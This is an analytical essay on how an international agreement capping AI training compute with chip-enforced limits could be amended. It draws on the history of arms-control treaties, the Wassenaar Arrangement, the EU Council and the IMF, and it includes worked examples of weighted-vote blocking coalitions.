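Four staff members at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for arguing that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction, wrote a draft treaty that goes a long way towards a joint veto over AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, somewhat less than developers had already used for several models by 2025. Inspectors in monitored data centres would enforce the ban at first, and on-chip mechanisms would follow as they became available. The draft is therefore a guide to who might hold the signatures, but not to how chips would check them.

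Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. All of the Council's proactive decisions would need consensus. A technical body would handle details such as training thresholds, and each Council member could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects the balance of power in AI, and that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few parties have to approve changes. The Council could add members, although each new one would presumably get the same veto.

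With two members, consensus is the only rule that requires more than one state's approval, so the parties don't need to choose a threshold. They would have to choose one if a third state joined. A 2-of-3 rule would give the newcomer the deciding vote whenever the United States and China disagreed, and neither is likely to want that.

Under the draft's revision article, the Council sends proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, and they take effect once the Council reaches consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments, which the Council must consider but need not adopt. The article gives these parties no vote and does not mention ratification. A state that objected to an amendment could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its larger AI chip clusters, and the remaining parties could still act against it if it pursued superintelligence.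 Ordinary parties would therefore depend on the United States and China never agreeing to an amendment that harmed the other parties. The Council must also invite all parties to a review conference every three years, starting three years in, but the article gives the conference no power to change anything. Scher and colleagues chose three years because AI moves quickly, and they accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

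The paper presents the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax thresholds or weaken provisions. But the article also covers changes that strengthen the terms, so one Council member could block a permanent cut in the training limit. When waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately without consensus, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. If alarming test results led to an emergency cut from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP and one member refused to confirm it, the old limit would return on the thirty-first day.

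The draft is stricter about individual training runs. A run above 10²² FLOP, which sixteen high-end 2025 chips could finish in about a week, needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A dispute between Washington and Beijing could therefore stop a run in Japan or Brazil, although neither country has a say in the Council. This is close to the veto over development that Aarne and Petrie describe, except that only two states hold it.

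Scher and colleagues also mention, without adopting it, a scheme in which new chips would need continuing approval from several parties to run. If a state withdrew, the others could stop approving its licences and its chips would stop working. Aarne and Petrie suggest almost the opposite for licences, where a signature from any one of several major states would keep a device running. Those states would then all have to agree to shut down anyone's chips, whereas the first scheme requires a kind of unanimity to keep them running.

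### Semiconductors and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments have already tried to keep a technical list covering chips up to date by consensus. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to subject to export controls. The United States, Japan, most EU countries and Russia are members, but China is not. Each member applies the list through its own laws and decides on licences itself.

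In late 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* predicted that Russia was unlikely to join any new consensus with the West on revising the list. Russia has vetoed updates since 2022 and kept controls on emerging technologies off the list, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*.

Despite the veto, the export control groups, Wassenaar among them, could still make incremental updates to their lists in 2025, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions revised entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors that were no longer militarily significant. It names no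 semiconductor items. Members could apparently still agree on matters unimportant to Russia's dispute with the West, but not on the most important technology.

Other members then acted outside the group, which they could do because members may control more than the list requires. The United States imposed its own controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and in 2023 it reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced further controls on chipmaking and quantum technology. Its *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) describes these as having "broad technical agreement" among international partners. According to Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral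 Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024), the new rule set up a permanent framework for controls that allies adopt together outside the multilateral groups, along with a licence exception.

The European Union had a more awkward problem because its common list followed the multilateral groups' decisions. Seven member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, adopted national lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* warns that these lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. In January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, the European Commission called for a way to add items that a few members had blocked but others supported.

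The European Commission got around the Wassenaar veto in September 2025 by using its delegated powers to expand the EU's common control list. The additions included chipmaking and testing equipment and advanced computing circuits, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to object, and the Commission published the regulation on 14 November, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. The EU had replaced a procedure in which any one of 42 states could block an item with one in which an item goes on the list unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) justifies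 the expansion on the grounds that EU states had committed themselves, as Wassenaar members, to control the additional items uniformly.

The workaround took roughly three years from the start of the vetoes. Just Security reports that the Netherlands did not extend its controls to older lithography machines until September 2024. By then, Chinese firms had stockpiled the machines, which they have since used to make more advanced chips than the machines were designed for. Russia's veto was only one reason for the delay. The Dutch hesitated for reasons of their own, and the United States imposed its first controls without an agreement among allies. A group without Russia would probably have moved faster, but its members would still have had to bargain.

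Acting outside the group also gives more power to its strongest member. In April 2026 a US House committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill that would apply American controls to chipmaking equipment exported by allies that failed to align with US restrictions within 240 days. The Dutch cabinet opposes the bill as an infringement of Dutch sovereignty. Under consensus, the Netherlands could have refused without risking this kind of penalty from the group.

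Acting outside the agreement, as Wassenaar's members did, would be much harder with a training limit enforced by chips. States that wanted a stricter limit could impose one by law, whatever the on-chip policy permitted, but only on their own developers, whereas the new export controls restrained China. Wassenaar's members could also manage without Russia, which is not an important supplier of advanced chipmaking equipment. If the United States or China blocked a lower training limit, the others could not get the same result without that country. States that wanted a looser limit could not act outside the agreement without different hardware, because their chips would block training above the agreed limit.

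Russia's obstruction led American and European officials to discuss in January 2024 whether to exclude it or carry on without it, an idea that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes as "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still on the membership list in December 2025. The other members could at least continue their work elsewhere, but under approver consensus, deleting a state's key from the chips is itself an update that the state would have to sign.

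## Amendment and ratification in arms control

Wassenaar's members can change their control list by agreement among officials because the list is not part of a treaty. To change a treaty, the parties usually adopt the new text at a conference, and governments then ratify it, in many countries only after a vote in the legislature. A state that lost the conference vote may still be able to delay the change by not ratifying it. Some treaties put technical details in an annex that the parties can change without ratification.

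### Three amendment rules

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated it, and it calls them the Original Parties. Article II of the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963, Centre for International Law text) allows any party to propose an amendment. If a third of the parties ask for a conference, the Original Parties must convene one. The amendment then needs the votes of a majority of all parties, including all three Original Parties, and takes effect once a majority has ratified it, again including all three.

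An amendment to the Partial Test Ban Treaty binds every party, even those that voted against it, once a majority of the parties has ratified it, including the three Original Parties, each of which has a veto. In 1991, when the treaty had 117 parties, 59 of them, including those three, could have imposed a new obligation on the other 58. This rule is closer than most treaty rules to how a signed chip update would work, since an on-chip policy would also apply to states that had not approved it.

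The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars all but five of its parties from having nuclear weapons, has many more veto holders. Article VIII (*Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) again requires approval by a majority of all parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states and every other party with a seat on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the day the proposal goes out. The Board has 35 members, nearly all of them parties to the treaty. If 34 states hold a veto and each independently approves an amendment with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them approve it is 17%, compared with 86% for three veto holders. The same states must then ratify the amendment, which binds only the states that have ratified it. The parties have never amended this treaty.

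The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any party veto an amendment to its main text. Under Article XV, an amendment needs positive votes from a majority of all parties, with no party voting against. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. The amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained or were absent, 30 days after the last of these ratifications.

Under this rule, each vote in favour adds another state that can hold up the amendment by failing to ratify. The Convention has 193 parties, so an amendment needs at least 97 yes votes. If each yes voter has an independent 99% chance of eventually ratifying, an amendment with 97 votes has a 38% chance of taking effect, and one with 193 votes has a 14% chance. A government that supports an amendment but doubts its parliament will ratify it would do better to abstain. This situation has not arisen in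 practice, because the parties have never amended the main text.

### The 1991 test ban conference

The preamble to the 1963 treaty committed the three Original Parties to seek an end to all nuclear testing, but they went on testing underground for decades. Of roughly 2,000 nuclear tests up to mid-1994, only 579 took place before the treaty, according to the United Nations' *Developments Since the Fourth Review Conference* (1994). Talks among the three on a complete ban stopped in 1980.

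Non-nuclear states then turned to Article II. *Partial Test Ban Treaty Amendment Conference Is ... On!* (Faille, 1989) describes their campaign from the inside. Parliamentarians Global Action, a network of legislators, had started it with Mexico's help. On 5 August 1988, the treaty's 25th anniversary, Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia submitted an amendment that would turn the partial ban into a complete one. In March 1989 Tanzania and Papua New Guinea brought the number of requests above a third of the parties, which obliged the Original Parties to hold a conference.

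Part of the attraction was that a majority could bind every party. William Epstein, a former UN official who had taken part in the 1963 negotiations, made this argument in Science for Peace's *A Total Nuclear Test Ban is the Best Way* (1990). Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa had joined the test ban but refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A ratified amendment would have barred them from testing even without their agreement. Epstein thought this gave the nuclear powers a strong reason of their own to support the amendment.

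The Soviet Union supported the amendment, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The conference met in New York from 7 to 18 January 1991, with 100 of the 117 parties attending. According to the United Nations, most of them favoured the amendment, while opponents argued mainly that a simple amendment could not deal with detecting underground tests.

The conference never voted on the amendment. With two Original Parties opposed, a vote in favour would have had no legal effect. The sponsors tried to keep the process going. Schrag's *Conference* describes how they could move for a recess, and how the president of the conference, Ali Alatas of Indonesia, could rule the motion procedural so that a simple majority would carry it. The United States and the United Kingdom wanted the conference to end after its two weeks. The parties voted by 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to have the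 president hold consultations and resume the work at an appropriate time. Only the United States and the United Kingdom voted against.

The 74 were well above the 59 votes an amendment needed, although some of them might not have voted for the amendment itself. The majority could control the schedule but could not change the text.

The British government said its objection was to the forum. In June 1991 the Earl of Caithness, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was the best place to discuss nuclear testing, according to Hansard (1991). Lord Kennet replied that the vote had been about whether to pursue a ban at all, and Lord Mayhew suggested the government should admit it wanted to test the warheads for its new Trident missiles. Later that year Britain told the UN General Assembly that it would need some underground tests to keep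 its weapons safe, effective and up to date. The Conference on Disarmament also works by consensus, so any of its forty members could have stopped the negotiations there, as Epstein pointed out for Science for Peace.

In December 1991 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Amendment of the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* by 110 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions. The resolution did not persuade the two opponents, whose position changed after the Cold War ended and the nuclear states began to suspend their own tests. In August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a complete ban.

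The non-nuclear states also had leverage from an upcoming vote in which no state held a veto. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a simple majority of the parties would decide in 1995 whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period, with no ratification needed. The parties extended it indefinitely on 11 May 1995, as part of a package that included a commitment to finish the test ban negotiations by 1996. Those negotiations were already under way by then, so it is hard to say how much the coming vote contributed to them, but the nuclear powers wanted the non-nuclear states' support for extension.

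The 1988 proposal to turn the Partial Test Ban Treaty into a comprehensive ban led instead to a separate treaty with a stricter rule, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Under the 1988 proposal, any of three states could have blocked the ban. The 1996 treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. Thirty years later, it is still not in force because several of the 44, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

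The veto decided the outcome of the 1991 conference, but the United States and Britain might not have stopped testing without it. If 59 other states could have bound them, they would probably have withdrawn from the treaty, which requires only three months' notice.

### Ratification as a second hurdle

Ratification gives power to people who did not take part in the negotiations, and this may have affected the scope of the 1963 treaty. The United Nations attributes the exemption for underground tests to a dispute over whether verification should include three or seven inspections. Robert McNamara, who was US defence secretary at the time, denied that verification was the reason. In a passage reproduced in UNIDIR's *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, he wrote that President Kennedy did not expect two-thirds of the Senate to approve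 a complete ban.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is probably the closest of these treaties to a training limit, since it also caps a measured quantity. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They negotiated the treaty in five weeks and then took sixteen years to bring it into force.

A dispute over measurement delayed the treaty's ratification. According to UNIDIR, the United States held off because it decided it could not rely on unverified information from the other side. American seismologists also thought that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. An American environmental group then ran monitoring stations near the Soviet test site with the Soviet Academy of Sciences and found that the bedrock there was considerably harder than in Nevada, which explained the readings.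 In 1988 scientists from each country attended a test in the other and measured its yield. The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, which took effect that December. The treaty had also committed both sides to keep negotiating towards a complete ban, but they never lowered the 150-kiloton limit.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe failed for a different reason. Signed in 1990, it capped the tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep in Europe. The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and some of its former members began to join NATO, so limits on two opposing blocs no longer made sense. In November 1999, the 30 parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the bloc limits with national and territorial ones, but it could not take effect until all 30 had ratified it.

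At the same summit, Russia had promised to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. NATO members refused to ratify until it had done so, and Russia replied that the promises were separate from the treaty. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved the adapted treaty at home. Russia removed most of its forces from Georgia but kept troops in Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. In December 2007 it suspended its participation in the original treaty and cited the failure to ratify the adapted one as one of its reasons. It withdrew in 2023, and NATO members then suspended the treaty.

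Few of the objections to the adapted treaty were about its limits. Each signatory could block the treaty by not ratifying it, and NATO members used this power to press other demands. States holding keys to an on-chip policy could do the same, for instance by refusing to sign a safety update until a rival lifted its tariffs.

Unanimity did work in one case under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. Russia had asked since 1993 for looser limits on its forces in the northern and southern flank regions, and it exceeded the limits when they took effect in November 1995, during the war in Chechnya. The other parties preferred new limits to an open breach by a major party, so in May 1996 all the parties agreed to redraw the flank zones. The change entered into force a year later. Under a hardware-enforced AI agreement, the chips would block any excess, so a state in Russia's position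 would have less to bargain with.

Even an amendment that nobody opposes can take a long time to ratify. The 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material mainly covered nuclear material in international transport. In July 2005 its parties adopted by consensus an amendment that extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material kept within a country. The amendment required ratification by two-thirds of the parties and took effect on 8 May 2016, almost eleven years later.

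Much of the delay came from domestic lawmaking. The amendment added crimes such as the sabotage of nuclear facilities, which many states had to write into their own law before ratifying. The US Senate approved the amendment in 2008, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until 2015, partly because of a dispute over whether to include the death penalty and wiretapping powers. The amendment also needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, which meant about 75 states in 2005, when the convention had around 110 parties, but 102 states in 2016, when it had 152. Each state that joined the convention without ratifying the amendment made it harder to bring into force. Chips would avoid this problem as long as the list of approvers stayed the same.

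### Changes without ratification

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for administrative or technical changes to its annexes. The annexes include three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. The Convention bans any toxic chemical that a state intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, so adding a chemical to a schedule mainly affects monitoring.

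A state sends its proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Convention, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the next annual conference decides. The conference tries to reach consensus and, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. The change binds all parties 180 days after the OPCW notifies them, without ratification.

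The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals to the schedules after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1, the strictest list, on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

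The Executive Council recommended the proposal in January 2019, but Russia's objection sent it to the conference. Russia dropped its objection after proposing additions of its own, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list*. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019 (OPCW, *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions*, 2019). Chemistry World reported that these were the first chemicals the parties had added since the Convention took effect in 1997.

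The changes entered into force on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research, the website of a chemist who studies chemical weapons controls. That was 600 days after the Western proposal, including the fixed 180-day waiting period. However, the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) says they entered into force for Canada on 5 February 2021, so they may not have taken effect for every party at the same time.

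Russia's objection delayed the change by some months, but under the two-thirds rule Russia could not have blocked it without support from many other states. This probably made a trade attractive, since Russia could get its own chemicals listed in return for dropping an objection that was likely to fail. The United States and Britain had no such reason to bargain at the 1991 test ban conference, because no amendment could pass without their consent.

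New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, was in force from February 2011 to February 2026 and made a similar distinction between substance and detail. Under Article XV, amendments to the treaty itself went through the same procedure as its entry into force, which required approval by the US Senate and the Russian parliament. But the two governments could change the treaty's protocol and annexes through a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, as long as the change did not affect "substantive rights or obligations". The Commission could settle how inspectors worked or which missile test data the two sides exchanged, but could not change the central limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

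The Commission had only two members, so each had a veto and it could not meet unless both attended. Russia called off a session due in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The Commission did not meet again before the treaty expired. A procedure that skips ratification is fast only while the parties want to use it. The same would be true of the two-member Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose for AI.

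The IAEA's Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997 that gives nuclear inspectors more information and wider access, has the easiest amendment rule. Its two annexes list the nuclear-related activities and equipment that a state must report. Under Article 16, the IAEA Board can amend these lists on the advice of a group of experts, and the amendment takes effect four months later. The Board normally decides by a majority of members present and voting, so a state without a seat can acquire new reporting duties that it had no vote on.

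The Board does not appear to have used this power. Nuclear exporters have meanwhile revised their own control list many times. An early version of that list was the basis for the equipment annex. Tsebelis's point that flexible rules do not guarantee amendment seems to hold here too. Possible reasons are that the Board prefers to work by consensus and that reopening the lists might discourage states that have not yet accepted the protocol.

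### Comparing the cases

The table measures time from the formal proposal where there was one, and otherwise as stated.

| Instrument | Who could block | Ratification | Time to effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1988 amendment | Any of three Original Parties, or half of all parties | Majority, including the three | Never | No vote on the amendment |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article VIII | Any nuclear-weapon state or other party on the IAEA Board, or half of all parties | Same states, plus a majority; binds only ratifiers | None adopted | Never amended |
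| Chemical Weapons Convention, main text | Any party voting no | All states that voted yes | None adopted | Never amended |
| Conventional forces treaty, 1996 flank change | Any party | All parties had to confirm approval | One year from agreement | In force 1997 |
| Conventional forces treaty, 1999 adaptation | Any of 30 parties | All 30 | Never | Four approvals at home; original treaty later collapsed |
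| Nuclear material convention, 2005 amendment | More than a third of parties | Two-thirds; binds only ratifiers | Almost 11 years from adoption | In force 2016 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | More than a third of those voting | No | 600 days | Novichoks and other agents listed 2020 |
| New START protocol and annexes | Either party | No | As the two sides agreed | Worked until Russia stopped attending |
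| Additional Protocol annexes | Half of Board members voting | No | Four months from adoption | Apparently never used |

Three of the nine rows show a completed change to the text of a treaty or a schedule. In each case, either all the major powers consented or the subject did not threaten them. No state in the table lost a vote on something it regarded as vital to its security. Most of the changes made without ratification concerned reporting, inspection or lists, but this may not mean that a narrow technical scope makes change easy.

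But states decide in advance which subjects will get an easy procedure, and they choose the ones on which losing would do them little harm. For example, Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the rules on challenge inspections, which allow one state to demand a sudden inspection of another, even though those rules are technical and in an annex. The speed of the Novichok decision is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if states put a more sensitive subject under the same rule. They might refuse to join, or object to every proposed change.

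A training limit is a sensitive subject, even though changing it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP alters only one digit in a file, much like adding a line to a schedule. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the lower limit would bar a developer from training such a model again. That makes the training limit more like New START's limit of 1,550 warheads, which the parties did not let the Commission change. The way chips add up operations and the format of the logs they exchange seem more like the contents of an annex.

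The Novichok case is some evidence that selection doesn't explain the whole pattern. The proposal was partly a response to the Salisbury attack, which Western governments blamed on Russia and Russia denied carrying out. The easy procedure still produced a result despite this bitter dispute. But Russia gave up little, since the Convention already banned the use of Novichoks as weapons. A lower training limit would take something away from the outvoted states.

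Another way to avoid an amendment is to write the conditions for a later change into the original agreement. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked for such clauses in treaties including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Washington Naval Treaty, and found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. For an AI agreement, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when development could safely go ahead. If the criteria were instead written into the original agreement, the parties would argue over them rather than over an amendment, and would have to agree while knowing much less about the technology.

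The record also understates the value of vetoes, because it includes only treaties that states were willing to join. During the test ban talks that began in 1958, the United States and Britain wanted an international control organisation that would decide by majority vote. The Soviet Union expected to lose such votes. According to UNIDIR, it demanded unanimous decisions, equal numbers of Western and socialist seats, and no more than one seat for the non-aligned states. In 1961 it proposed that the organisation have three heads, one each for the communist, Western and neutral states, and each with a veto. Disagreement over who would control and operate the detection system helped block a treaty for years.

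The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union negotiated the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It had no control organisation, and each of the three kept a veto over amendments. The quick agreement does not prove that the veto was necessary, since leaving out underground tests had also removed the hardest question about inspections. But the Soviet position in earlier talks suggests that Moscow would not have accepted majority rule over its own obligations. Many states joined without a veto, and the treaty had 122 parties by mid-1994. These states presumably saw little danger in an amendment that both Washington and Moscow had to approve.

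The test ban seems to have suffered little from being hard to change. By 1990 all its parties had complied with it, and a ban on atmospheric explosions made as much sense then as it had in 1963. The conventional forces treaty was also hard to change, but its limits assumed two blocs, one of which disappeared within a year of signature. An agreement that caps training compute would be more like the conventional forces treaty. The parties would have to revise the limit regularly just to keep its original effect as training methods improved, and if one amendment went unratified, they could be left with a limit that none of them would have chosen.

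## Qualified majorities and weighted votes

Any one of 30 governments could stop the adapted conventional forces treaty by not ratifying it. Under a qualified majority, a change can take effect despite a few refusals. The parties then have to agree how many refusals are enough to stop a change, and whether every state's refusal should count equally.

### Counting refusals

When a change needs k of n votes, the blocking minority is n − k + 1. If b votes are missing, n − b remain, and the change fails when n − b is less than k. Under a 4-of-5 rule, one refusal leaves four signatures, which is enough, but two refusals leave three, which is too few.

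Aarne and Petrie's formula for the number of votes needed to block a decision, n − k, is one too low. The error hardly matters with 100 votes, but under a 4-of-5 rule it would lead every state to think it had a veto when none did.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that some states could have more votes than others, and that even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate votes for itself. The parties can also require a second majority, counted differently.

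### Two working systems

The Council of the European Union uses a double majority for about 80% of EU legislation, according to its *Qualified majority*. A proposal passes if at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) vote for it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, as a missing signature would on a chip.

Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so they could block a proposal together if only population counted. But a blocking minority must include at least four states, so a proposal with 24 states in favour passes whatever their population. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that this stops a few populous states from blocking decisions. The threshold rises to 72% of the states, or 20 of 27, if neither the European Commission nor the EU's foreign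 policy chief put the proposal forward. An AI agreement could similarly set a lower threshold for proposals from a neutral technical body, if the parties could find one they trusted.

The EU shows that states will accept laws they voted against. It is weaker evidence about how military rivals would behave, because EU members share a court and still require unanimity for most decisions on defence, foreign policy and tax.

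Each member of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a quota, which sets how much it pays in and most of its voting power. Changing quotas requires 85% of the total vote, according to the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016). The United States has 16.49% of the votes, according to Yaregal's *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota* (2026), so it can block a change alone, although the rule doesn't name it.

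No other member can do this alone, but a group can. Gold (1976) made this point in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* when he was the IMF's general counsel. Germany, France, Britain and Italy have a combined 17.55% of the vote, based on the shares listed in the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*.

The American veto has delayed two reforms. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give emerging economies more weight, and Congress took more than five years to approve the package, according to Devex's *3 things to know about IMF quota reform*. By January 2016, 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted the accompanying amendment. Without the American share of 16.74%, the total would have been 77.3%, short of the 85% required.

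In December 2023 the IMF's governors agreed to raise all quotas by half. By late October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, which has 17.42%, had not, and without it the total could reach only 82.58%. A US spending bill passed in March 2026 left the increase out, the journalist David Lawder reported. In October, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the United States was still working to secure approval from Congress, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*. The IMF's board can extend the deadline by a simple majority of votes cast, so a single state can delay the increase but cannot block it permanently by letting the deadline pass.

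Changing the weights themselves requires meeting the same threshold. The IMF's quota formula combines GDP (50%), openness to the world economy (30%), economic variability (15%) and reserves (5%). But the 2023 increase raises every quota by the same percentage, which leaves relative shares almost unchanged. Japan's quota is still slightly larger than China's, at 6.47% against 6.40%, although China's economy is more than four times the size of Japan's.

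Whether a state can block an amendment alone depends on the threshold as well as the voting weights. According to Gold, an amendment to the IMF's founding treaty needed four-fifths of the votes in 1976. The United States can block an amendment alone today because the threshold is now 85%, but it could not if the threshold were still four-fifths. A state with a shrinking share of the votes could likewise keep its veto over an on-chip policy by persuading the others to raise the threshold k.

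A blocking share may also give a state influence over matters that never come to a vote. The IMF scaled back its work on several climate and social issues under pressure from the Trump administration, according to GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump's hostility toward global institutions*. The United States is also the IMF's largest contributor and could threaten to leave, so its veto may not have been the main reason.

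Other states have tolerated this arrangement for decades, but the IMF has less power over them than hardware enforcement would. Gold explained that an 85% vote on exchange-rate arrangements could produce only a recommendation, and each member kept the right to choose its own exchange-rate arrangement.

### What the votes could measure

The parties to an AI agreement would have to choose what to weight votes by. Population is easy to measure and changes slowly, but the United States would almost certainly reject it, because India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people and the United States has about 4%.

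Weighting votes by installed compute, meaning the total capacity of the AI chips in a country, would match each state's votes to what it stands to lose. It would also reward states for building data centres, which is odd in an agreement meant to restrain AI development. If the threshold was 67%, a state with 70% of the compute could pass any change alone, so the parties would have to cap its share of the votes.

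Votes based on chip production would go to the states most able to leave, since they could make chips without the enforcement device. The other members most need these states to stay, which is an argument for giving them more say. But the industry spans several countries. American firms design most of the leading chips, a Dutch firm makes the most advanced lithography machines, and factories in Taiwan make most of the finished chips. China claims Taiwan, so Beijing and Washington would probably disagree about who should cast its votes.

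The parties could also follow the IMF and weight votes by contributions to the agreement's budget. This would be simple, but rich states could buy influence over what other countries' chips may compute.

All these measures except population could change a lot within a few years. Weights fixed at the start would go out of date much faster than the IMF's, and a state that benefited from the old weights could block new ones if it held a veto. Recalculating them every year by formula would avoid that problem, but would give states a reason to dispute one another's figures.

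### One hundred votes among five states

Suppose states A, B, C, D and E have 35, 30, 15, 10 and 10 votes, and a change needs 67 of the 100. The blocking minority is 34 votes, so A has a veto. B does not, because the other four states have 70 votes.

A change passes only if A and B agree and at least one other state joins them, or if A, C, D and E all agree. C has 50% more votes than D or E but the same influence, because any of the three can supply the votes that A and B lack. Voting weights can therefore be a poor guide to influence.

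B could reasonably worry that the other four would pass the kind of discriminatory rule that Aarne and Petrie fear. If B's developers train models mostly with 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than 32-bit arithmetic, the others could pass a rule that counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. B's developers would then reach the training limit after much less useful work, and the others could defend the rule as a simpler way to count.

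Like the major states in Aarne and Petrie's account, B would bargain for a veto, and it needs only four more votes. Suppose it gets three from C and one from A, so that the shares become 34, 34, 12, 10 and 10. A and B can then each block any change, and with 68 votes together they can pass any change that the other three oppose. The 32 votes held by C, D and E can no longer affect any outcome.

B's remedy therefore exposes the smaller states to the abuse that B feared, just as unanimity among a few approvers would.

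### Adding a count of states

The parties can prevent this by requiring a change to have 67 votes and the support of at least three of the five states. A and B then need one more signature, so they cannot pass a change that C, D and E all oppose. The chip would add up the weights, count the signers and accept the new policy only if both totals were high enough.

In the table, as before, each state independently supports a warranted change with probability 0.8 and an unwarranted one with probability 0.2.

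| Shares | Requirement | Warranted change passes | Unwarranted change passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35, 30, 15, 10, 10 | 67 votes | 0.72 | 0.021 |
| 34, 34, 12, 10, 10 | 67 votes | 0.64 | 0.040 |
| 34, 34, 12, 10, 10 | 67 votes and three states | 0.63 | 0.020 |
| 34, 34, 12, 10, 10 | 67 votes and four states | 0.57 | 0.004 |

Under B's bargain for a veto, warranted changes pass less often, and unwarranted ones pass nearly twice as often because they need only two signatures. Adding the three-state requirement halves the chance of an unwarranted change and barely reduces revisability, since A and B will usually find a third state to support a good proposal.

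This protects the smaller states only if they vote together. A and B need just one of them, so they can offer a trade concession to whichever asks for the least. Requiring four states would make this harder, but A and B could still offer concessions to the two that ask for the least.

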